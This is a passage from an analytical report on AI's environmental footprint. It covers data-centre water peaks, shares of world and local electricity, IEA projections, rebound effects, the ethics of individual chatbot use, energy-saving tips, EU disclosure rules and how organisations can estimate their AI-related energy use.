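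Yearly averages also hide seasonal variation. Many data centres evaporate little water in cool weather and a great deal during heatwaves, when everyone else also needs more. According to Han and colleagues, a data centre's use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. A site that uses 100 million litres a year averages 0.27 million a day, but at ten times the average it would need 2.7 million litres on the hottest day. The town has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough to meet that peak. In *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, Ren (2026) told Vermont legislators about a planned "zero-water" data centre in Wisconsin with an estimated peak of 30 times its average.

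Some towns can't meet such peaks. When 23 million litres a day were requested for a planned data centre in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority replied that "we just don't have the water".

Operators can avoid evaporation by cooling with air alone, but this takes more electricity. At one company's sites in Nevada, the data centre that mostly avoids evaporation has a PUE 6 to 10% higher than the one that relies on it. If Google made the same change, it would save about 1.1 litres per kWh on site, while power plants would consume up to 0.5 litres more. Total water use would fall, but emissions would rise by 6 to 10%. Google says it will use air cooling in normal operation at new data centres where water is very scarce, and it still uses water elsewhere to save energy. That seems a sensible compromise, though it will make Google's average water use per prompt an even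 poorer guide to the effect on any particular town.

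## When a total counts as significant

People who disagree about whether AI uses a significant amount of electricity often accept the same estimate of how much it uses. One person compares it with the world's consumption, another compares it with the growth in demand, and a third lives near a data centre and worries about the local grid. It also matters how much carbon is emitted in generating the electricity and how easily companies could use less of it. Chat's use is small by nearly all of these measures, but the total for AI is small by some and large by others.

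### Share of the world's electricity

The world used about 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's mid-2026 forecast. At 1 to 6 TWh a year, all ordinary chat would account for 0.003 to 0.02% of that, or roughly what the world uses in 20 minutes to two hours. Ritchie puts AI's share at around 0.5%, or about two days' worth, and the share of all data centres at 1.5%. The data-centre share is slightly low, since data centres' 485 TWh is 1.7% of the total.

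Electricity is also only part of the energy people use, because most vehicles and boilers burn fuel directly. Ritchie estimates that data centres account for less than 0.5% of all final energy use, and AI for less than 0.2%.

This test is flawed because almost anything looks small next to the world total. AI's half a per cent of the world's electricity is as much as 44 million people use at the world's average rate. Chat's share is as much as 0.3 to 1.7 million people use at that rate.

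### Share of the growth

Growth in demand needs a separate test because utilities have to build power plants and lines to meet it. World electricity use rose by 3% in 2025, or about 830 TWh. Data centres added about 70 TWh, which is 8% of the increase and about five times their share of total use. Chat would have accounted for less than 1% of the increase even if all its electricity use had been new that year.

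The IEA projects data centre electricity use under four sets of assumptions, or cases. The Base Case is its central projection.

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Strong AI growth, limited by shortages of equipment and grid connections | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, with the shortages resolved over time | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in the Base Case, but more efficient computing | 868 | 1,013 |
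| Headwinds | Slower adoption and less investment | 833 | 942 |

The cases differ by only 175 TWh in 2030 because, as Ritchie explains, much of the supply is already "locked in". A data centre takes years to build, and chips and grid connections are scarce. By 2035 the gap is almost 700 TWh, but the IEA describes its 2035 figures as exploratory. The projections date from April 2026. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the agency's later *World Energy Outlook* stresses the "profound uncertainty" created by the Hormuz crisis.

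In the Base Case, data centres add 460 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the agency's forecast that demand from all uses will grow by 5,400 TWh over the same period. Data centres would account for about 9% of that growth, and AI-focused ones for about 6%. If chat grew tenfold from the top of its range, to 60 TWh, it would account for 1%.

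The share is much higher in the United States, where data centres' electricity use would rise from 224 TWh to 426 TWh. That increase would make up almost half of the country's growth in demand, partly because other demand is growing slowly. Ritchie points out that Americans are buying electric cars more slowly than people in some other countries, nearly all of them already have air conditioning, and the country isn't adding much heavy industry. China's data centres would add 160 TWh, four fifths as much as America's, but total Chinese demand is growing by more than 5% a year, so their share of the growth is smaller. In Japan the share is more than half, according to the IEA.

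A large share of growth in electricity demand is therefore good evidence that a country's utilities have to plan around data centres. It is weaker evidence that data centres use an extraordinary amount of power, because the share can also be large when other demand is growing slowly.

### A few crowded grids

The case for calling AI's electricity use significant is strongest at the local level. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity, and they used about a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. By some projections, Virginia's share has since risen to 40%, though Ritchie considers these less certain. The problem arises mainly because data centres are concentrated in a few places. Ritchie notes that powering all the world's kettles or washing machines from a handful of places would also cause bottlenecks.

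Data centres are likely to remain geographically concentrated. The IEA defines a cluster as at least 500 MW of data centres within a 100 km radius, and about 60% of the world's capacity is in such clusters. That share would exceed 70% if companies built everything they have announced. The agency examined 21 very large AI data centres under construction in the United States, with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW. Nineteen are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, and many will use far more power than that city does.

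Chat could also matter locally if one place had to supply all of its electricity. At the top of its estimated range, the world's ordinary chat draws about 700 MW on average, which one of the larger data centre sites could handle. If that site were in Ireland, it would use a fifth of the country's electricity. But companies spread the work over many data centres. Worldwide, chat uses at most about 1.2% of data centre electricity. If it uses that share in Virginia, it accounts for around 0.3% of the state's electricity.

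Local forecasts may overstate demand because developers often apply for more grid connections than they will use. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, reached more than 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, but the requests alone can cause problems. In Alberta, Canada, requests exceeded the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 GW.

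The IEA found no clear relationship between electricity demand and prices across American states and several countries between 2019 and 2024, so demand from data centres does not necessarily raise other people's bills. More demand can even lower the price per kilowatt-hour where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. However, state and national averages can hide local increases.

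The clearest warning comes from PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia. PJM uses auctions to set what power plants are paid to be available when demand peaks, and the price reached its legal maximum in the two latest auctions. The independent market monitor named the expected growth of data centres as a key cause, though delays in connecting new power plants also contributed. Customers may therefore pay more because of data centres that are still unfinished.

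### Emissions

The IEA projects that emissions from data centres' electricity will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total and less than 1.5% of emissions from all energy use. Electricity use would grow about 2.5-fold over the decade, so the projection relies on emissions per kilowatt-hour falling by roughly a fifth. At that lower rate, the Lift-Off Case would produce about 480 million tonnes.

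Chat's 0.4 to 2.3 million tonnes is at most a little over 1% of what data centres emit today.

AI's small share is still a concern because countries are trying to cut their emissions, and a source that doubles makes this harder whatever its size. Data centres also compete for clean power. The IEA expects global solar output to rise by around 600 TWh in 2026, more than eight times the growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025, but any solar power used by new data centres can't replace coal.

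The IEA estimates that known AI applications, such as software that tunes industrial processes, could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely, about three times what data centres would use in the Base Case. But many energy companies lack the skills and data to achieve this. Economic growth from AI could also raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4%, and the agency warns against combining these effects into a single net figure. The savings would mostly come from specialised software, so they do little to offset the footprint of chat.

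### Electricity that companies could save

A small total can still matter if the use behind it is easy to avoid or brings little benefit. Leaving the lights on in an empty office is wasteful even though it makes almost no difference to the national grid.

For chat, the easiest way to save energy is probably to avoid unnecessarily long answers. In the Microsoft team's simulation, a long answer uses about 10 Wh and an ordinary one 0.73 Wh. Suppose people send 10 billion prompts a day, one in ten gets a long answer, and half of those long answers are no more useful than ordinary ones would have been. Avoiding that half would save about 1.8 TWh a year, as much as 170,000 American homes use. The one-half share is only an illustration, because nobody has published a good measurement of it, but Oviedo and colleagues note that performance often improves very little beyond a certain model size or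 amount of reasoning.

Companies could achieve much of this saving by choosing a suitable model for each question. The IEA recommends this but says competition and users' expectations push companies to offer more capability than a task needs.

The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI as the Base Case, so it gives some idea of how much electricity use is avoidable in data centres as a whole. The net saving in 2030 is 77 TWh, at least 12 times as much as all chat uses now. The IEA mentions better-sized models among the reasons, but its figures by type of data centre suggest that another large one is lower electricity use at the sites ordinary companies run for themselves, which tend to be inefficient. Those sites use 106 TWh less than in the Base Case, while large technology companies' sites and rented data centres use slightly more. More than half of the net saving is in cooling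 and other overhead rather than computing.

Some of the strain on local grids is avoidable too. The IEA calculates that existing power systems would have room for all the new data centres it expects by 2035 if data centres could reduce their demand for 9 to 88 hours a year (0.1 to 1% of the time). The obstacles are mostly commercial. Operators face penalties for interrupting their customers' work, and electricity is cheap compared with the chips that would sit idle.

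Whether the remaining electricity is worth using depends on what people get from it, and no measurement of watt-hours can settle that.

### Forecasts that overshot

An old objection to such projections is that earlier ones were badly wrong. Besides the 1999 warning about the internet, Oviedo and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that data centres would use 8,000 TWh by 2030, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. They expect 600 to 800 TWh, about a tenth of that.

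Even the lowest of the IEA's four cases for 2030 is above 800 TWh, so the figure Oviedo's team offer as a correction may itself be too low. They also say that data centres' share of American electricity peaked at around 2%, but it is now about 5%. Efficiency held demand down for years before it began to grow quickly again.

The IEA also uses a safer method, based on expected server shipments, and already allows for large efficiency gains. Growth in 2025 matched the projection it made that April, although a single year is a weak test. If its 2030 figure were ten times too high, as the 2015 forecast was, data centres would use about 95 TWh in 2030, a fifth of what they used in 2025. The errors in older forecasts give little reason to expect such a fall.

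### How efficiency can raise use

Efficiency reduces the total only if use doesn't grow faster. For text, the arithmetic is:

change in total energy = growth in tokens ÷ gain in efficiency

If prompts and answers stay the same length, a tenfold fall in energy per prompt means that each token uses a tenth of the energy. Total energy use then grows only if the number of tokens rises more than tenfold. A fivefold rise would halve the total, and a fifteenfold rise would increase it by 50%.

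The rebound effect is the part of this growth that the efficiency gain causes, for instance by making AI cheaper. Economists express it as a share of the expected energy saving. A tenfold efficiency gain would save 90% of the energy if use stayed the same. If the gain led people to use five times as many tokens, the saving would be only 50%, so the rebound effect would have cancelled 44% of the expected saving. When the effect exceeds 100%, total energy use rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

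The IEA believes something like this is happening with AI, and Oviedo and colleagues, though optimistic, accept that better efficiency doesn't guarantee a lower total. For ordinary chat, the effect is more likely to come from companies using the efficiency gains to run larger models and longer reasoning than from lower prices, since most people use free chatbots.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

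For AI as a whole, use is clearly growing faster than efficiency. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though the energy per task fell. If it fell tenfold, as the IEA claims for recent years, the amount of work must have risen about fifteenfold. If it fell closer to fourfold, as the trends in the IEA's full report imply, the amount of work rose about sixfold.

A sixfold or fifteenfold rise in work is possible. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue. Given that growth in users, a sixfold rise in work would mean that the average user did twice as much with AI, and a fifteenfold rise would mean five times as much. Agents could easily account for either increase. But this is only a rough check, because AI-focused data centres also do a lot of work that users don't request, such as training.

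None of this shows how much of the growth came from efficiency. Many people would have started using AI anyway because the models got better, and companies were already investing heavily in new data centres. A strict estimate of the rebound effect would require knowing how much people would have used AI if efficiency had stayed the same, which nobody can observe.

The chip shortage makes a large rebound likely for now. According to the IEA, manufacturers can make enough high-end memory for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. While companies want more computing than they can get, they will probably keep every server busy, and better software will let them produce more tokens with about the same electricity. Efficiency could lower the total more once the shortage ends, because companies might then order fewer servers.

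For ordinary chat, by contrast, electricity use may have risen or fallen in 2026. ChatGPT's daily prompts have probably grown between 1.4- and 2.2-fold since mid-2025. If efficiency improved fourfold over roughly the same period, the energy used by chat would have fallen unless the average prompt now involves about two to three times as many tokens. Reading speed limits how much longer visible answers can get, but a model can easily generate that many extra tokens in hidden reasoning. No chatbot company publishes its average number of tokens per prompt.

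## How much weight a person's own chat habits should carry

All ordinary chat together uses little electricity by most measures, but chatbot users still have to decide whether to limit their use. People turn off lights even though doing so makes no visible difference to the grid, and some think about prompts the same way. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, found that some informed writers call personal use too small to worry about, while others urge people to use AI more responsibly.

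### The two arguments

Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, gives the fullest case against worrying:

1. The climate responds to total emissions, whatever activity they come from.
2. A prompt adds almost nothing to a person's total.
3. People will make only a few changes for the climate, and campaigners get few chances to suggest them.
4. So people should put their effort into changes that cut far more, such as a cleaner grid, fewer flights or an electric car.

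In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Masley estimates that a prompt causes 0.28 g of CO2 emissions, about three times the location-based figure for a Gemini prompt. The estimate starts from 0.3 Wh, raised to 0.5 Wh to cover training. Masley multiplies this by the average emissions of American power plants, plus 48% because American data centres use dirtier power than average, then adds 4% for making the chips. An average American causes roughly 150,000 times as much CO2 in a day as one prompt does. Ritchie comes to the same conclusion about individual use, writing "I have stopped worrying about it and I think you should too" (quoted in Taylor-Watt's *AI's environmental impact*).

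The opposite case combines several writers' points:

1. Small amounts add up when a billion people do the same thing.
2. Companies build data centres because people use AI, so every user helps to justify the building.
3. Driving and flying do more harm, but that doesn't excuse a smaller harm.
4. So people should avoid AI use that they don't need.

Sasha Luccioni, who led the study of the 3 Wh myth, said in a talk reported by AI for Good that each query may use little energy, but if everyone generates selfies and pictures of kittens, "this really adds up". Innes accepts that the footprint of one text prompt is negligible and objects only to people who use that fact to dismiss the total from billions of prompts.

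### Do small amounts add up?

Total emissions from chat grow with the number of users, but chat's share of those users' emissions stays the same. If chat makes up a thousandth of each user's emissions, it also makes up a thousandth of all users' combined emissions. Masley concludes that an activity too small to matter in one person's footprint is also a poor target for a mass campaign.

If everyone halved their use of chatbots, and companies used correspondingly less power, the world would save 0.5 to 3 TWh a year. Spread over a billion users, that is 0.5 to 3 kWh each a year. A tumble dryer uses roughly 3 kWh in one cycle.

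Innes imagines much heavier use, with "a couple of billion people" sending a hundred or so prompts a day. That would be 200 billion prompts a day, 80 times ChatGPT's count in mid-2025. At 0.73 Wh each, they would use 53 TWh a year, which is a lot of electricity but only about 0.2% of the world's total.

At 0.28 g per prompt, 100 prompts a day add about 0.07% to an American's emissions, not the 0.007% Masley gives in the essay. The correction hardly changes Masley's conclusion.

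Restraint can still be worthwhile when the share is small, because some savings take almost no effort. Suppose someone sends 20 prompts a day at 0.73 Wh each, or 5.3 kWh a year. A standing instruction to keep answers short might halve that, and it takes a minute to write. Spending five seconds before every prompt wondering whether to send it would take ten hours a year, during which the laptop alone would use about 0.5 kWh.

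### Does skipping one prompt change anything?

Skipping a prompt may save energy on average, even though servers keep running whether or not one person sends it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes a similar argument about buying a chicken in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most single purchases don't affect his orders, but every 25th purchase triggers an order for 25 more. A buyer who doesn't know where the count stands therefore causes one extra chicken to be ordered on average.

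The same reasoning works for a company that adds computing capacity in blocks, each large enough for N prompts:

expected effect of one prompt = (1 ÷ N) × energy of a block = average energy per prompt

In Oviedo and colleagues' formula, a server might use 206 kWh a day to answer 690,000 prompts. If the company adds a server each time daily traffic grows by 690,000 prompts, one extra prompt a day has a 1-in-690,000 chance of causing an extra 206 kWh of daily use. The expected effect is 0.30 Wh, the same as the average per prompt.

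But companies build according to forecasts, not in proportion to current use, because data centres and power plants take years to finish. Prospect reports a wait of five to seven years for a new gas turbine, so a company that orders one now must predict demand in the 2030s. Today's prompts may influence that prediction through the traffic figures that investors see. Nobody has measured this effect, which could be smaller than the average, or larger if investors treat this year's growth as a sign of more to come.

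The chip shortage further weakens the link between a person's chat habits and electricity use. While it lasts, skipping a prompt may only free capacity for another user and leave total electricity use the same.

Even when spare chips are available, skipping a prompt at first saves less than the average energy per prompt, because servers also draw power when idle. With the power draws that Oviedo and colleagues assume, the immediate saving is about 76% of the average on a full server and 61% on a half-full one.

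The average still seems a sensible default, since the errors run in both directions. Masley also tests a much larger effect, in which each user leads ten friends to send as many prompts. One prompt would then account for 2.8 g of emissions, which is still tiny, but 100 prompts a day would add up to about 100 kg a year, or 0.7% of an average American's emissions. So the case for ignoring heavy chat use depends somewhat on how much users influence others.

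### What moral philosophy adds

Philosophers disagree about whether an effect too small to notice can matter morally. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can, because an act may be wrong as one of a set of acts that together cause harm. On his view, a prompt isn't harmless just because nobody could notice its effect, but any harm it does is still small.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong took nearly the opposite view in "It's Not My Fault" (2005). He could find no defensible principle that makes it wrong to take a Sunday drive in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He placed the main duty on governments and held that citizens are obliged to press them to act. If he is right about the drive, his conclusion applies even more clearly to a prompt, since a 30-mile drive emits as much CO2 as 34,000 prompts at Masley's rate of 320 g per mile.

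Julia Nefsky objects to Kagan that some collective harms have no trigger point, so a single act may have no expected effect. In later work she argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making the difference by itself, as long as the outcome is not already settled. Her view gives people a reason to join a collective effort, but the strength of that reason depends on what the effort could achieve. For chat, the effort could save at most the few terawatt-hours that all prompts use. None of these four positions gives people a reason to worry about a prompt before they worry about a car journey.

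### Is comparison with worse things an excuse?

Critics accuse Masley of "whataboutism", or deflecting criticism by pointing to something worse. Masley replies that everything people do emits some carbon, so they can only set priorities by comparing activities. Without comparisons, someone might feel as guilty about a digital clock as about a flight across an ocean.

This is a good answer for someone deciding what to change first, but it doesn't justify wasteful use of AI. That person could drive less and also ask for shorter answers.

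Much therefore depends on whether small efforts crowd out large ones. Masley cites surveys in which only 23% of Americans had thought a lot about climate change, and 65% rarely or never discussed it with friends. This is decent evidence that campaigners should not waste a conversation on prompts, but it doesn't show that someone who sends fewer prompts then flies more. The premise about limited attention therefore supports advice to campaigners better than advice to individuals. A 2025 commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School applies the premise to policy and argues that discouraging people from using chatbots makes little sense: "much better that they insulate their homes and disconnect their hosepipes".

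Stamps (2026) notes in *The Machine Behind the Machine* that BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint in an advertising campaign in the early 2000s, while its oil production rose. Attention to individual habits can suit an industry, though the idea's origin doesn't make footprint calculations wrong.

Computer Weekly's *IT Sustainability Think Tank* warns, by contrast, that users have no incentive to change if AI companies carry the whole environmental burden. But for ordinary chat, even paying the full price would give users almost no incentive, since the electricity for 100 prompts costs about half a cent at the Washington, DC, price that Masley uses. For a heavy user of agents, the electricity would cost about 40 cents a day, which an employer with thousands of such users would notice.

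Masley also claims that chatting can lower a person's emissions by taking up time they would have spent driving or gaming, but this depends on what the chatting replaces. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley estimated that one prompt uses about as much energy as 10 to 20 minutes of Netflix. By that estimate, spending an evening chatting instead of streaming would slightly raise a person's energy use.

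### From a hundred prompts to a coding agent

Ritchie calculates that a person who asks 100 text questions a day uses about 30 Wh, as much electricity as the average American uses in just over a minute. A heavy user of agents uses 2.4 kWh a day, about 7% of the average American's electricity, which Ritchie says is "not nothing either". The American average includes each person's share of the electricity used by factories, shops and offices.

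The 30 Wh figure is based on a typical prompt, so the table below also uses the mean values from the Microsoft team's simulation. The last row comes from the programmer Hadley Wickham. Emissions are for electricity only, calculated using the 2023 American grid average of 348 g per kWh.

| Person | Electricity per year (kWh) | Share of an average American's electricity | Emissions per year (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
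| 100 prompts a day at 0.3 Wh | 11 | 0.09% | 4 |
| 100 prompts a day at 0.73 Wh | 27 | 0.2% | 9 |
| 100 prompts a day, one in ten long (1.7 Wh) | 62 | 0.5% | 22 |
| Ritchie's heavy agent user, every day | 880 | 7% | 300 |
| Wickham's coding agents | 600 to 2,200 | 5 to 18% | 210 to 780 |

The upper end of the last row is Wickham's own result. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, added up a little over six months of coding-agent use, which cost $5,871. The energy estimate starts from Kimi K3, an open model with public speed benchmarks. A server with eight recent Nvidia chips would draw about 15.9 kW at full load, including cooling. Wickham assumed the server runs at 75% load and arrived at 0.14 kWh per million tokens.

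Closed models have no such benchmarks, so Wickham assumed that a model that costs ten times as much per token also uses ten times as much energy. That gave 0.2 kWh per dollar, which works out to about 2,200 kWh and 780 kg of CO2 a year.

The calculation seems to count the server's unused capacity twice. At 75% load, a server uses about 10% more energy per token than at full load. Wickham adds this 10% to the full-load power and then divides by the smaller number of tokens. Under the audit's assumption about idle power, the server would draw about 13.1 kW, not 17.5 kW, and the yearly total would be about 1,650 kWh.

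Prices are also an unreliable guide to energy use because profit margins differ. Wickham's agents processed about 6 billion tokens, nearly all of them stored text. At the energy per token that Zeke Hausfather estimated from Claude Code logs, they would have used only about 600 kWh a year. The true figure could be anywhere between that and the price-based estimate, but even 600 kWh is more than 50 times the 11 kWh in the table's first row.

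Wickham then compared the agents' footprint with the rest of the household's. By the audit's figures, the agents used 10% as much electricity as the home and 2% as much water as the garden's irrigation system. Their emissions were 3% of those from Wickham's 45 flights in a year, so skipping two average flights would have saved more carbon than giving up the agents. Wickham decided that the irrigation probably needed changing.

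Someone who only chats can safely ignore the footprint. Someone who runs agents all day uses about as much additional energy as a large household appliance does, and that use deserves the same occasional check. The argument about demand also applies more strongly to this person, because a company probably learns much more about future demand from $11,000 a year in spending than from another free account.

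### What the usual advice saves

Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* collects common tips, several of them tested by computer scientist Ivana Drobnjak. Halving answer length cut the energy use of one of Meta's Llama models by 50%, while halving prompt length cut it by only 5%. The first four rows of the table apply such findings to someone whose 20 ordinary prompts a day use 5.3 kWh a year.

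| Change | Saving per year (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Ask for answers half as long | 2.7 |
| Write prompts half as long | 0.3 |
| Skip ten "thank you" messages a day | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Turn off reasoning for one simple question a day | 3.4 |
| Start each agent task in a new session (heavy agent user) | 530 |

The advice against saying "thank you" to chatbots has received far more publicity than it deserves. *Small Talk, Big Impact* measured an average of 0.245 Wh for the model's reply to a thank-you, as much as a median Gemini prompt, even though the model had only 8 billion parameters. But the researchers ran one request at a time, used 32-bit numbers, and made the model process the entire conversation again, all of which raise energy use. On a busy commercial server, a 30-token reply would use about 0.03 Wh.

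Rudeness may waste energy. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) compared users with different levels of politeness and found that impolite users got the least information per watt-hour. The differences were small, though, and the study looked at politeness throughout a conversation, not at a final "thank you".

Switching to a smaller model can save a larger fraction of the energy. In Drobnjak's tests, specialised models for tasks such as translation used 15 to 50 times less energy than Llama 3.1, with slightly better results. For one person, switching saves at most the energy of each prompt, so an organisation that translates thousands of documents a day has much more to gain.

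The magazine's tip to stay in one chat per discussion could backfire. It saves the user from explaining the background again, but the model has to reread a growing conversation. The effect is large with agents. If the 60% saving estimated for programming sessions holds for Ritchie's heavy user, as the table's last row assumes, that saving alone would equal the energy used by 48 people who each send 100 prompts a day at 0.3 Wh per prompt.

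In an experiment described in *Right sizing everyday LLM use*, participants who saw a rough comparison of energy and cost became more willing to use a search engine or a small model for simple tasks, but still wanted stronger AI for difficult ones. The experiment recorded what people said they would choose, so it can't show whether the change would last.

### What companies and governments can change

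One decision by a chatbot company can save more energy than millions of users can by cutting back. If ChatGPT handles 3.6 billion prompts a day, lowering the share of very long answers by one percentage point would save about 130 GWh a year. Five million people who each send 100 ordinary prompts a day would have to give up chatbots to save as much. The company could lower the share of very long answers by changing its default model, or by sending simple questions to a model that doesn't reason at length.

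Companies also decide where the work happens. According to Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, the impact of a query can vary dramatically with the data centre, the grid and even the time of day. Users can't see or choose any of these. India's grid emits roughly 15 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as France's. But moving data centres to clean grids helps less than this ratio implies if they take clean power that other customers would have used. Contracts for clean power have a similar weakness unless they lead to new wind or solar farms.

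Governments can deal with problems that neither users nor individual companies will solve. They can speed up clean power construction, make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause, and require them to cut demand at peak hours. The economist Meghan Busse, interviewed by KQED, expects AI's effect on the planet to depend mainly on how people build and power it. Her view is compatible with Masley's advice, which ranks voting and work on the electricity grid far above any lifestyle change.

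A person can stop worrying about prompts and still object to a gas-powered data centre. Taylor-Watt, in *Contextualising AI assistants' environmental impact*, defends this combination, and Innes, in *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use’s environmental impact*, similarly tells academics to demand accountability from developers. Pressing a company or a legislator seems a better use of an hour than rationing prompts, because success would change how everyone's use is powered.

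### What companies have to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. This does little for users because the documents go to regulators, not the public. The Green Software Foundation adds that the Act doesn't require carbon figures, cover hardware manufacturing or set a standard measurement method.

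Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the reporting duty covers inference. De Vries-Gao reads it as covering only training. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) also found that the energy used for inference had dropped out of the reporting rules, and proposed an interpretation that would bring it back. But MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the law as covering both training and operation.

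Enforcement is also in dispute. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman about the code of practice that the European Commission had agreed for developers. He argued that the code excuses developers who lack energy data and so makes the duty to disclose energy use unenforceable, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

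The Commission is working on better rules, and in spring 2026 it consulted developers about how to measure energy across a model's life, including inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results may support an energy and emissions label for AI. Spencer Jones (2026) reports in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* that the Commission also consulted on a rating scheme for data centres. EU law already requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy and water use every year, but the figures cover whole buildings, so customers can't use them to work out what a particular model uses.

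Luccioni and colleagues argue for much fuller disclosure. They examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share released with direct environmental data peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter went to models whose developers had published no data that outsiders could use to estimate their environmental impact. Without such data, the researchers argue, buyers can't compare products, governments can't write well-founded rules, and journalists repeat figures like the old 3 Wh estimate.

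Companies often cite competition to justify secrecy. Luccioni's team reply that food companies compete fiercely and still print their ingredients. Google's study supports this reply, since the company published its median energy per prompt without revealing the size of its models. A mean and a yearly total would reveal more about its business, but regulators could receive those figures in confidence or publish them after a delay.

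Disclosure would probably change ordinary chat very little, because an accurate label would show most users a tiny number. It would help people who buy AI in bulk, plan power grids or write software that calls a model millions of times. Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability* reports that Luccioni advises companies' sustainability staff to have their technology buyers require energy and water figures from developers. A university with 30,000 accounts has more bargaining power with developers than any one of its students.

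### What an organisation should count

An organisation that assesses its AI use should start with the parts most likely to be large. Suppose a university has 30,000 students and staff who each send an average of ten chat prompts a day. It also has 300 heavy agent users who work 240 days a year, and one server with eight H100 chips in an older machine room with a PUE of 1.6.

| Use | Calculation | Electricity per year (MWh) |
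|---|---|---|
| Chat | 30,000 people × 10 prompts × 0.73 Wh × 365 days | 80 |
| Agents | 300 people × 2.4 kWh × 240 days | 173 |
| Its own server | 7.14 kW × 1.6 × 8,760 hours | 100 |

The agent users make up 1% of the people but use more than twice as much electricity as everyone's chat combined. The single server also uses more than all the chat, and it would still use about 38 MWh a year if it sat idle. A survey of how often students use ChatGPT would miss most of the electricity use.

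At the American grid average, the chat causes about 28 tonnes of CO2 a year. By Masley's estimate, six people flying from Europe or America to a conference in Sydney and back emit as much. A university that discourages chatbots to protect the climate but never reviews its travel has its priorities wrong.

For chat, an estimate based on the number of users is enough. Agents and software that calls a model automatically need actual usage records, with separate counts of new input, stored text and output for each model, because energy use differs so much between them. The organisation should meter its own servers, including their idle hours, and list image and video generation separately. Its electricity bill already includes laptops and office servers, so it should not count them again.

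Luccioni and colleagues recommend setting thresholds, so that staff examine heavy or energy-intensive uses closely and spend little time on the rest. They also want organisations to write down their assumptions and what they left out. Organisations should report a location-based carbon figure, with any market-based figure beside it, and report training separately. They should state the region for water figures and give a range for each total, because a single number for agents could easily be wrong by a factor of three.
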